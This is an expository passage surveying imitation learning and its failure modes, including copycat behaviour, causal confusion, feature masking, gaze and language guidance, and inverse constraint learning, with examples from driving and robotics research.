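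To check that imitators behave this way, Wen and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six simulated robots they tested, the imitator was more predictable than the expert it had learned from, with prediction errors 3 to 38 times smaller. The more an imitator repeated itself compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some runners modelled on half a cheetah, with one front leg and one back leg, never started moving.

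Removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information about the next one, since the two are usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues' solution uses an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal summary of the scene. The imitator is penalised when the adversary succeeds. The adversary also receives the correct next action, from which it can already infer whatever the two actions have in common, so the imitator is penalised only for the extra information its summary contains about the previous action. Wen and colleagues combined this with an information bottleneck like the one Peng and colleagues used for discriminators.

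The walker's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. A one-legged hopper's reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. A humanoid's rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. DAgger, which instead used a thousand questions to the expert, did better than the adversary on the walker, with a reward of 2,170.

For the hopper, a version with the adversary but no bottleneck made errors about ten times as large as ordinary cloning's when predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward. An engineer who chose between them by log loss or squared error on held-out recordings would have picked ordinary cloning, despite its lower reward.

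The method needs someone to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature. It also has not yet brought a significant improvement for robots that see through a camera, as most cars and household robots would have to.

### What a causal graph adds

In the cases so far, the imitator could see everything the expert driver saw, and the difficulty was knowing which parts she used. Sometimes the driver sees something that the imitator cannot. Whether this matters depends on what that thing affects besides her actions.

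Suppose a song on the radio influences which of two equally good lanes a driver takes, and the imitator can't hear the radio. The imitator can still choose each lane as often as she does, and its trips will go just as well. Now suppose she slows down when she notices ice on the road. An imitator that can't detect ice can slow down on as many mornings as she does, but it can't tell which mornings are icy. The ice is a confounder, a common cause of an action and its outcome, because it affects both her speed and the risk of a crash.

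An imitator that can't see ice on the road can still learn when to slow down if the driver it copies can't see the ice either and slows down because of a temperature warning on the dashboard. The ice then influences her only through the warning, so an imitator that responds to the warning as she does will slow down on the same mornings.

A causal graph makes this kind of reasoning systematic. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, including causes that nobody recorded. Given the graph, designers can use the sequential π-backdoor criterion to look for a set of visible features for each action. Once the imitator takes these features into account, no hidden common cause should link the action to the outcome. If such sets exist, the imitator can copy how the expert acts given those features and expect the same results. Otherwise, the recordings and graph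 are not enough to guarantee that the imitator will match the expert.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example with a robot ant in a maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass to judge this by, and wind both disturbs the compass and pushes the ant. While the wind blows from one direction, the compass reading predicts the expert's turns well. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass walks into walls. In the graph, arrows lead into the compass from the wind and from the ant's orientation, but no arrows lead out of the compass. The criterion therefore excludes the compass and keeps the ant's position, joint angles and speeds.

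Earlier methods of this kind could handle only short tasks, because the graph had to include every variable at every step. Tagor and colleagues find the right features within a window of a few steps, then slide the window along the task. They prove that this is valid if influences reach back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure stays the same throughout. They also replace cloning with SQIL and IQ-Learn, which estimate the long-run value of each action. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts when the disturbance differed from the one in the demonstrations.

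| Task | Expert | Cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Without the causal step, SQIL and IQ-Learn also failed on almost every attempt, so better learning methods did not make up for responding to the wrong features. The results for the large humanoid maze are too low and too close together to mean much.

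During training, while the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the ordinary versions scored about as well as the causal versions, and sometimes better, because the compass was informative. The ordinary versions would all have passed a test under those conditions.

All of this depends on knowing the graph. Tagor and colleagues knew which way the arrows pointed because they built the simulations, but an engineer with a real car has to supply that knowledge. Their ant's orientation stays hidden, so it does not fully satisfy the criterion. It still succeeded because the remaining features were informative enough.

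An imitator might also try to use the recent past to infer what the expert saw. This is risky for a reason related to the copycat problem. In the recordings, a slow speed over the last few seconds is evidence of ice because the driver had seen the ice, but the imitator's own slow speed is not, because the imitator can't see the ice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) develops an algorithm that uses history to recover some of the hidden information while avoiding misleading correlations of this sort, with guarantees on how quickly it learns.

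### Masking features in a large robot model

De Haan and colleagues' masking method assumed separated inputs, which large image-based models don't have. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that this separation isn't strictly necessary. Their system, Causal-ACT, masks random parts of a network's internal description of an image during training, then searches for the mask that earns the most reward in trial runs.

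The researchers tested Causal-ACT on a simulated two-armed robot that had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. In the demonstrations, six other cubes always lay in the same places. The ordinary imitator succeeded in 89% of attempts with those cubes present and in 23% after the researchers removed them. Causal-ACT's success rate fell from 96% to 82%.

Part of the improvement came from training with masks, since a randomly chosen mask reached 48% without any search. Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes in the demonstrations gave between 34% and 91%, depending on how often the demonstrations had only a few extra cubes. So variety in the data can work better than a search for causes, at least when an engineer can guess what will change. The search may also have missed the best mask, because the image description has 153,600 parts and there are far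 too many possible masks to try them all.

### Tracing failures to particular demonstrations

Another option is to leave the imitator's inputs alone and remove the demonstrations that taught it the wrong lesson. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how the imitator's success rate would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more in training:

1. Run the imitator several times, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
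2. For each action in those runs, estimate how much each demonstration made the imitator more likely to take it.
3. Multiply these estimates by the score of the run and add them up for each demonstration.

A demonstration that mainly encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low total, and the engineer can remove it and train again. Step 2 uses influence functions, an approximation that avoids retraining the model once for each demonstration.

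In one test, a real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrators pulled the book out horizontally unless another book lay on top of it, in which case they pulled it out vertically. Both movements were equally common, but the horizontal one usually appeared with a white background. The researchers tested the robot with a white background only. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. CUPID traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white. When trained on a set with fewer of these demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts.

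Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. Here it apparently picked out the stacked book instead of the background. The mistake is understandable because the robot failed when there was a stacked book. Every test had a white background, so the background could not help the classifier separate success from failure.

Agia and colleagues also provide evidence against the variance test. Two other methods in their comparison favoured consistent, predictable demonstrations. On the bookshelf task, these methods favoured the horizontal pull, which varied less, and barely improved the robot's performance. In another task, a robot had to tuck a bin under a receptacle, and the demonstrators either slid it into place or picked it up and moved it. Sliding was more consistent and twice as common, so the imitator always slid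 the bin. After the researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution, sliding failed every time. The methods that favoured consistency kept too many sliding demonstrations, while CUPID shifted the balance towards lifting, and the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

CUPID can undervalue demonstrations that matter for safety when the test runs leave out the situations they show. If no child runs into the road in 25 test drives, a demonstration of braking for a child has hardly any influence on the score, and someone using CUPID to shrink the training set might remove it.

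### When the shortcut is an exact solution

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where more data doesn't help to correct a misleading correlation. More data is the usual remedy because a larger collection is more likely to include exceptions. In the paper's system, a large robot model, which stays unchanged, proposes each movement. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and a small network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the model's.

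If the small network receives the large model's proposal as an input, it can learn to cancel that proposal instead of building on it. Suppose the model proposes moving 10 millimetres and the operator moves 7, so the correction is −3. If the small network receives the 10, it can learn to predict the operator's 7 directly from the scene and then subtract the 10. Adding this correction back to the proposal cancels the model's contribution. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. The small network then has to learn the whole task from a handful of interventions.

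More data would presumably make the clone better, but it would not change that equivalence. The proof covers only this arrangement, in which the misleading input is part of the quantity to be predicted, and does not apply to brake lights or compasses.

The remedy is to withhold the proposed action from the small network and give it only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding the small network raised the success rate to 95%, but the rate fell to 40% when the small network also received the proposed action. The large model calculates that action from the same camera images the small network receives, so the remedy probably depends on the small network being unable to repeat the calculation.

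Guo and colleagues also chose by hand which features were relevant. Operators move slowly when they make fine adjustments near the target, and the researchers treated this pace as a side effect of remote control. They kept the operator's path but replaced the pace with the model's own. When they kept the operator's pace too, success fell to 77.5%, so they were right to discard it for this task. But people also slow down near things they might damage, and an imitator that discarded the pace would approach a child's hand as fast as it approaches a socket.

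### Irrelevant stretches of a demonstration

Sometimes a whole stretch of a recording is irrelevant. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* (EIL), give the example of a cook who stops to wipe away sweat while cutting potatoes. Treating this as random noise doesn't work, because wiping one's face is a smooth and sensible movement. EIL compares demonstrations of the same task, keeps the moments that correspond, and excludes stretches with no counterpart in other demonstrations. In simulation and on a real robot, the resulting imitators performed comparably to ones trained on clean demonstrations.

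This applies the variance test to time and has a similar weakness. If one cook in fifty pauses to move the knife out of a toddler's reach, that pause has no counterpart in the other recordings either.

### Features that never vary

On every trip, the driver wears her seat belt and has the radio tuned to the same station. Both features have zero variance, so dividing by the variance gives each an infinite weight, no matter how many more recordings of the same commute we add.

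Recordings can also leave unclear which features the driver responds to. In an ordinary traffic light, the red lamp is always at the top. An imitator that stops for a lit lamp at the top and one that stops for a red lamp will therefore agree on every recording, and no method that uses only those recordings can determine which one responds to the same feature as the driver. The two will disagree when the car first reaches a light mounted on its side.

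Showing the driver a picture of a sideways traffic light could settle whether she responds to its colour or its position, and retuning the radio could show whether the station affects her driving. Taking away her seat belt would be less informative. That trip and the next several thousand would go just as well without it, so a test that scored only completed journeys would make the belt look as irrelevant as the radio station. Recordings of people driving also can't show the consequences of dangers they always avoid. But asking the driver whether she would rather do without the belt or the radio station would show within seconds that the belt matters more.

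## Asking people which features matter

Demonstrators usually know a good deal about why they acted, so one remark from them can resolve an ambiguity that any number of similar recordings would leave open. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) explains this with a linear example. Suppose a robot's movements are a weighted sum of its observations, and W* holds the weights that the person uses. If two observations always vary together, there are nonzero weights V whose contributions cancel out in every recording, so W* + V fits the demonstrations exactly as well as W*. For example, if a bowl always stands 10 centimetres to the left of a cup, "reach for the cup" and "reach 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl" describe the same movement, and the person can show which one they meant by saying "pick up the cup".

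### Markers and spoken descriptions

In Dai and colleagues' method, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the task aloud while performing it. Training then has three steps:

1. A camera reads the positions of the markers. A vision model finds the objects that the person marked or named, and the software blacks out the rest of each image.
2. The imitator learns from the blacked-out images. Part of its internal description of the scene has to match the marker positions. The rest can hold anything else that helps to predict the person's actions, such as whether a light on the coffee machine is on.
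3. A second network learns to produce the same description from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

The researchers also erase the markers from the images digitally, so that the robot doesn't come to depend on seeing them.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that lay on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. After 120 demonstrations, Dai and colleagues' robot almost always picked up the block from the middle of the table as well, while five other methods succeeded there less than 20% of the time. However, their robot had also trained on extra images of the block in random places, labelled with its position, and some of its advantage probably came from those labels.

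### Where the demonstrator looks

An eye tracker collects similar information without any extra effort from the demonstrator. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn each recorded gaze point into a blurred spot on the image. They add fainter spots for the moments just before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter. The imitator is a neural network, and its internal activity forms a rough map of which parts of the image it is responding to. Training minimises

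cloning loss + λ × (squared difference between the activity map and the gaze map)

where λ sets the importance of the gaze. The finished imitator doesn't need an eye tracker.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. Using gaze raised scores by an average of 13% over ordinary cloning, although scores fell slightly in three games. The researchers then drew the player's previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done to produce causal confusion, and the average gain rose to 27%. The 179% in the paper's abstract is a comparison of the size of its gains with those of rival methods. In simulated driving, gaze improved a combined score for completing routes and avoiding collisions by about 8%.

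In some games, gaze recovered only part of the lost score. In *DemonAttack*, cloning scored 734 normally and 263 with the previous action on the screen, and gaze raised that to 437. OREO, an earlier method that hides random objects during training and uses no gaze, achieved the same 13% gain in the ordinary games. Its gain was only 11% with the previous action on the screen, so gaze seems most useful when there is a strong misleading cue that people ignore.

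People also look at things they don't use. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted, and discarded any episode in which this happened. A driver will glance at an advertisement at a bus stop, and a gaze map would mark it as relevant. But gaze can also reveal precautions that don't show in a driver's actions. If she checks her mirror before changing lanes and the road behind is clear, she steers just as she would have without looking, but the eye tracker records the check.

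### Teaching a missing feature

Some relevant features are relations between objects, such as how close a mug of coffee comes to a laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let people teach these directly. The person holds the robot's arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They call this movement a feature trace. Every position in the trace should have a higher feature value than all the later ones, so a trace of 31 positions provides 465 comparisons. A network φ learns to assign values that agree with them, using

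P(s has a higher value than s′) = exp φ(s) / [exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)]

A few ordinary demonstrations or corrections then show how much weight the new feature should have.

These traces can include situations that a careful demonstrator avoids, which is useful for safety. Recordings of a careful driver's commute never show a half-metre gap at speed. To teach the idea of "too close", a driver could approach a padded dummy car slowly and then back away.

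The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. Suppose it knows only about the mug's tilt and its height above the table, and someone pushes the robot's arm sideways, away from the laptop. The push changes neither tilt nor height, so the features the robot knows can't explain it. The robot compares the actual push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on its known features. If the difference is large, it requests feature traces.

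Experts needed only about four traces to teach simple features such as distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues then tested 12 novices, who dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. When the robot lacked just one relevant feature, the reward learned using the novices' version of it was more accurate than the reward a neural network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When novices taught all the features, the reward was not reliably more accurate, apparently because each feature was too rough. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, so the study did not test whether they would have thought of them. Even someone who has thought of an abstract feature such as comfort may find it hard to teach this way.

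### Turning an instruction into a list of features

An instruction is usually easier to give than a feature trace. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn a task description into a mask that hides irrelevant features from the imitator. In simulation, the masks were similar to ones people had designed and took a fraction of the time to produce. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) describes the procedure, in which a program lists the contents of the scene in words and a language model then identifies which of those features matter for a task such as throwing away a can.

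Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply the idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model sets m_j to 1 if the jth number is relevant and to 0 if it isn't. Training adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

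Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the situation s with random noise added to its jth number. The penalty is zero if changing the irrelevant numbers doesn't change the reward.

A simpler approach is to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros. That worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, because a feature masked by mistake could not be recovered. With the penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask, and the method stayed reliable.

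People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. To clarify these, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person took a detour around a table, they probably meant "Stay away from the table". This method recovered the intended meaning 76% of the time. The results table shows the quality of the masks this produced.

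| Instruction | Numbers marked relevant that really were | Relevant numbers that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks, but the masks still left out about one in eight of the relevant ones. For safety, leaving out a relevant number is a more serious error than including an irrelevant one.

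Hwang and colleagues used simulated preferences for most of these tests. The method also did better than the alternatives on a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts.

### Copying the reasons as well as the actions

If the driver who braked for a child had said "there's a ball, so slow down" aloud, a single recording would have shown that she was reacting to the ball. Thought Cloning, a method from 2023, trains an imitator on people's thoughts along with their actions. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) points out that this method needs a record of what the person was thinking at every step. In the paper's experiments, Thought Cloning's performance also fell by almost 40% when the imitator wasn't told its goal.

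Their own method, MIMIC, has a model that handles images and text write the thoughts. It looks at eight clips of demonstrations at a time and describes what is distinctive about each, as if it were the person acting. A second model learns to generate similar "inner speech" from recent images. The probability of an action is then

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, m) p(m | s)

where the sum runs over possible thoughts m. Two people in the same situation can act differently because they have different thoughts. A user can also write the first thought, to steer the imitator towards one style of behaviour.

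On a simulated task of pushing a box into line, MIMIC raised the success rate from 66% to 80%. With other settings, it succeeded 72% of the time but reproduced more of the variety in human behaviour. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, its average score with a simulated human partner rose from 116 to 152 in one kitchen.

It is less clear that the content of the thoughts caused the improvement. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the inner speech with random numbers, the imitator did worse than MIMIC but still better than ordinary cloning. The thoughts are also guesses from clips of the behaviour, so they can't include a private reason that the clips don't suggest. And because Trivedi and colleagues prompt only for phrases that distinguish one clip from another, a precaution that everyone takes, such as wearing a seat belt, would never appear. Developers also train language models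 on written reasoning, which is easier to collect.

### Sharing people's sense of what is similar

Nobody can ask about every situation in advance, so a system has to extend each answer to similar cases. This works only if the system and the person agree about what is similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a household robot penalised for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that stealing other things is also bad, without trying it. A robot that grouped actions by the object involved might instead avoid buying candy.

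Researchers asked people to rate the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, and how similar the actions were to each other. A simple learning program then chose actions and received the moral ratings as rewards. In each run, the program used the similarity judgements of one of about 20 language models. It practised on 25 of the actions and was then tested on the other 25. The closer a model's similarity judgements were to people's, the higher the program's average reward and the fewer immoral actions it took, both in practice and in the test.

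The same pattern held for honesty, fairness and most of the other values they tried. The exception was the difficulty of an action. For that, human-like similarity did not significantly help with the unfamiliar actions, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult. In a separate simulation, the researchers deliberately corrupted the similarity judgements. Past a certain level of corruption, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity.

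The correlation across language models is suggestive, but those models differ in many other ways, and a better model may be better at everything. The set of actions was also small, and all the raters were English speakers in the United States. Still, the simulation supports a causal explanation, because it corrupted the similarity judgements and changed nothing else.

### What asking costs

Explaining a task takes time that a person could use to demonstrate it. Dai and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving ten people five minutes to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. People gave about 11 demonstrations when they only demonstrated and about 9 when they also explained. The researchers then trained robots on seven minutes of pooled data from each condition. The robot trained with explanations succeeded in more than 77%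 of tests, compared with about 40% for the other, despite having fewer demonstrations. The study was small, with nine arrangements of the table and three training runs, and eight of the ten participants had used robots before.

Dai and colleagues also claim to prove that the number of demonstrations required grows exponentially with the number of features, but their formulas don't support this. In the linear case they analyse, the total squared error in the weights is proportional to d/N, where d is the number of features and N is the number of samples. Halving the number of features therefore halves the data required. This is a smaller reduction than exponential growth would imply, but asking is still worthwhile because it takes only a few words.

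The number of demonstrations saved depends on which method is used for comparison. Hwang and colleagues found that a method that received the same instructions without using them for masking needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as theirs. A method that replaced irrelevant numbers with zeros needed at most 33% more than theirs. Recording gaze requires special equipment, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues got reasonable results in two games when only 20% of the recordings included gaze data.

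### What people leave out

Dai and colleagues assume that people know which features they use and can point them out, though they accept that a demonstrator could forget an essential object and that some visual cues are subconscious. For example, an experienced driver might slow down beside a parked van because she half-noticed a pair of feet beneath it, but later say only that the road felt narrow. If the software then blacked out everything except the road and the van, the imitator would see her slow down beside some vans and not others for no visible reason.

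People also fail to notice things that matter. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, suggest that someone who has mostly driven in southern California may have learned to ignore ice. If asked what matters, this driver would leave ice out. Inferring a reward from her driving doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice and applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which explained the behaviour by adding a reward for driving on ice. Even the best-fitting reward reproduced the behaviour poorly, because the driver had overlooked the ice rather than wanted to drive on it.

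Banerjee and colleagues instead infer from behaviour what a driver tends to overlook. In a realistic driving simulator, 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover these tendencies. Their method could help correct people's own accounts, but so far it has been tested only on simulated drivers.

Common-sense precautions are a different problem, because people know about them but don't think to mention them. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", Hwang and colleagues count a mask as accurate if it keeps only the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. That mask treats the position of the person in the scene as irrelevant, so training would penalise any reward that changed depending on whether the mug of coffee passed beside her or over her lap. A real robot would presumably have a separate system for avoiding collisions, but that would cover only the precautions its engineers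 thought of.

An obvious improvement would be to ask the language model which features matter for avoiding harm as well as which matter for the instruction, and to keep both sets. The wording of the question probably matters for people too. A driver asked what she pays attention to on the way to work might list the traffic lights and the car in front. If she were asked what would make her brake immediately, she would probably mention a child running into the road, even if that has never happened on her recorded trips.

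## Learning the limits that people keep to for safety

A driver who can name the dangers she watches for would still struggle to list everything she never does. For example, she doesn't overtake on blind bends or reverse out of her drive without looking, and she probably doesn't think of either as a decision. These habits are harder to find in recordings than habits that help complete the task.

Many of the limits that people keep to for safety matter only in rare situations. Suppose a child runs into the road in one recorded clip out of 100,000, and the imitator gives the driver's emergency braking a probability of 1%. The log loss on that clip is 4.6, which adds only 0.000046 to the average loss. Weighted scores can make such clips count for more, but only if the recordings contain them and an engineer knows which ones to weight.

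Other safety habits consist of not doing something. A recording of the driver staying behind a lorry on a blind bend looks the same whether she is holding back for safety or doesn't want to overtake. The variance test can't separate these cases either, because she stays behind the lorry every time. To tell them apart, the learner needs some idea of what she would have done without the safety limit.

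Inverse constraint learning takes a reward as given, such as reaching a destination quickly, and predicts how someone who cared only about that reward would behave. It then searches for a hidden limit that would explain why the person being observed behaved differently.

### Inferring a limit from a detour

Suppose people are walking across a park to a gate. The direct route is 10 metres long and crosses a patch of grass, and the detour around the patch is 14 metres long. The walkers prefer short routes but are a little noisy, so we can use the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, with a cost of half a unit of reward per metre:

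P(detour) = e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 12%

A walker with no reason to avoid the patch would therefore take the detour 12% of the time. The chance of that walker taking it five times in a row is 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. If the patch is off limits, the detour is the only route left, so five detours are certain. Someone who thought beforehand that one patch in 1,000 was off limits should now think the odds are about 40 to 1 that this one is.

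Walks that never come near the patch provide almost no evidence about it. Suppose other people walk 10 metres to a bench on the far side of the park, and going by way of the patch would take 30 metres. Even with no reason to avoid the patch, a noisy walker would take the longer route only about once in 22,000 trips, so it means little that nobody does. A thousand of these walks provide less evidence about the patch than a single detour around it.

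In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) use this reasoning to search for limits. A candidate limit can forbid a place, an action or any other feature of behaviour.

1. For each candidate, calculate how much of the behaviour expected without limits it would rule out.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate that rules out the most.
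4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when a new limit reduces the KL divergence between recorded and predicted behaviour by less than a threshold.

The search needs a threshold because forbidding a place that nobody visited never makes the recordings less likely. Without one, the search would end up forbidding every unvisited place. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their simulations. Forbidding the patch reduces the divergence by 2.1 given the walks to the gate, and by about 0.00005 given the walks to the bench.

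The method can still forbid too much. A harmless spot that 15% of walkers would cross also passes the threshold if nobody happens to cross it, since −log 0.85 is 0.16. That happens 44% of the time with five walkers and about 4% with twenty. Scobee and Sastry also found in simulation that more demonstrations led to fewer false limits.

They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They took the reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty space. The method found the obstacle, but it forbade only enough of the one-foot squares the obstacle covered to make visits to the others unlikely. It also forbade three free squares.

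The method can also miss real limits. In one simulated grid, the rules prohibited moving diagonally up and to the left. The method missed this limit because the goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. The missed limit matters only if the system is later given a goal on the left.

The method also works only if the reward is correct. People might take the detour because it is shady, and unless the reward includes shade, the method will wrongly infer that the direct route is prohibited.

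### Using different tasks and different people

The natural remedy for false limits is to watch people do different tasks in the same place. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) was an early attempt to learn a limit shared by several tasks. Its algorithm samples routes that the demonstrator seems to have rejected for a reason, and looks for an unsafe region consistent with both those routes and the safe demonstrations.

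*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method alternates between training a policy for each task to earn as much reward as possible within the current limit and changing the limit to penalise whatever these policies do that the experts don't.

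Learning limits this way from a single task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. The learner's policies are partly random, so they occasionally go everywhere they can reach, and the easiest way to separate them from the expert is to forbid every place she didn't go. Other tasks take the expert to some of those places, which shows they are allowed.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. The robot had ten tasks, each with a different destination. A limit learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate limit from each task and then combining them didn't work either. Training one limit on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

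With enough tasks to learn from, a system that keeps to the learned limit will provably be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind. This guarantee applies to the average over tasks, so the system could fail to learn a limit that matters in one task out of 10,000 without noticeably changing the average. Identifying a limit exactly is much harder and could require as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action.

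Choosing which tasks people demonstrate may be more efficient. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks new start and goal points so that the next demonstrations reveal more about the remaining unknown limits. In the park, we could ask someone to walk between two points on opposite sides of a patch we are unsure about, instead of recording another thousand walks to the bench.

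Demonstrations from different people can help in a similar way, provided the learner doesn't mistake their preferences for rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that drivers who are cautious, aggressive or fond of scenic roads are all subject to the same speed limits and lane boundaries. Their method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, and adds a limit only if it makes the demonstrations of all the groups, taken together, more likely.

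One test of the method used a grid of 36 squares and 20 demonstrations, half from a simulated walker who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. Neither walker ever stepped into the water, and the method correctly inferred that water was forbidden. It also forbade several dry squares that neither walker had any reason to visit, evidently because two kinds of walker were too few to cover even such a small map.

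### Imagining what the expert turned down

Some methods let a learner explore to find the limits, and it may break them in the process. Others use recordings of unsafe behaviour, which someone has to collect. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids both by having the system generate hypothetical examples of unsafe behaviour.

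The system first learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the expert's actions slightly at random, and predicts what would have followed. If a variation would have earned more reward than the expert got, counting the reward expected afterwards, the system treats it as an example of something forbidden, because an expert who was doing as well as possible would have taken the better option if it had been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference holds when the expert and the predictions are perfect, and use it as a rule of thumb otherwise.

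In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured how well the learned unsafe region overlapped with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method that also works from fixed recordings. They then trained policies for five simulated robots on data that left out every step the learned limit marked as unsafe. Violations were 34.6% to 96.8% lower than with the earlier method, even though that method had learned its limit from 200,000 additional recorded steps, some of them possibly unsafe. One four-legged robot had 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 under the earlier method, but its reward was about a tenth lower.

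These are good results for a method that needs no examples of accidents. Its assumptions are less convincing when applied to people, who often pass up better options for no particular reason. If a driver goes at 80 kilometres per hour on an empty road because she is enjoying the view, and the reward counts only progress, the method treats her speed as evidence for a speed limit of 80.

Real failures are useful evidence when they are available. *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns from them, motivated by the way novices often bump into things while learning to steer a wheelchair. The user only has to say which attempts failed. The algorithm initially treats every point of a failed attempt as unsafe, then clears the points that also appear in successful attempts, so it attributes the failure mostly to the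 moments before the collision. In a preliminary simulation, it correctly located a single obstacle, but it also rated one harmless area as less safe because few successful attempts had passed through it.

### The hazard and the point of no return

A learned limit may not be the one the person had in mind. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, with no room to swerve, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so a driver who avoids hitting walls will never be within 25 metres of one at that speed. Recordings of her driving fit the rule "don't hit the wall" and the rule "don't be within 25 metres of it at 20 metres per second" equally well.

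Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that a rule against failure itself and a rule against entering any situation from which failure is inevitable always lead to the same best behaviour. They also show that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning recovers the second rule. The set of situations that this rule forbids is called a backward reachable tube.

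This is convenient for an imitator with the same vehicle, because it learns to react while there is still time. But the learned limit depends on the car's brakes. A loaded lorry that slows by only 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop, so a limit learned from cars would let it get within 30 metres of the wall, too close to stop in time. An engineer who knew where the wall was could recalculate the distance for the lorry.

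### What driving systems needed besides imitation

Developers of self-driving cars found early on that ordinary recordings don't teach enough about danger. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth. The network received a simplified map of the road, traffic lights and other road users instead of raw camera images. With imitation alone, it still got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets, or hit them, when it could have steered around them.

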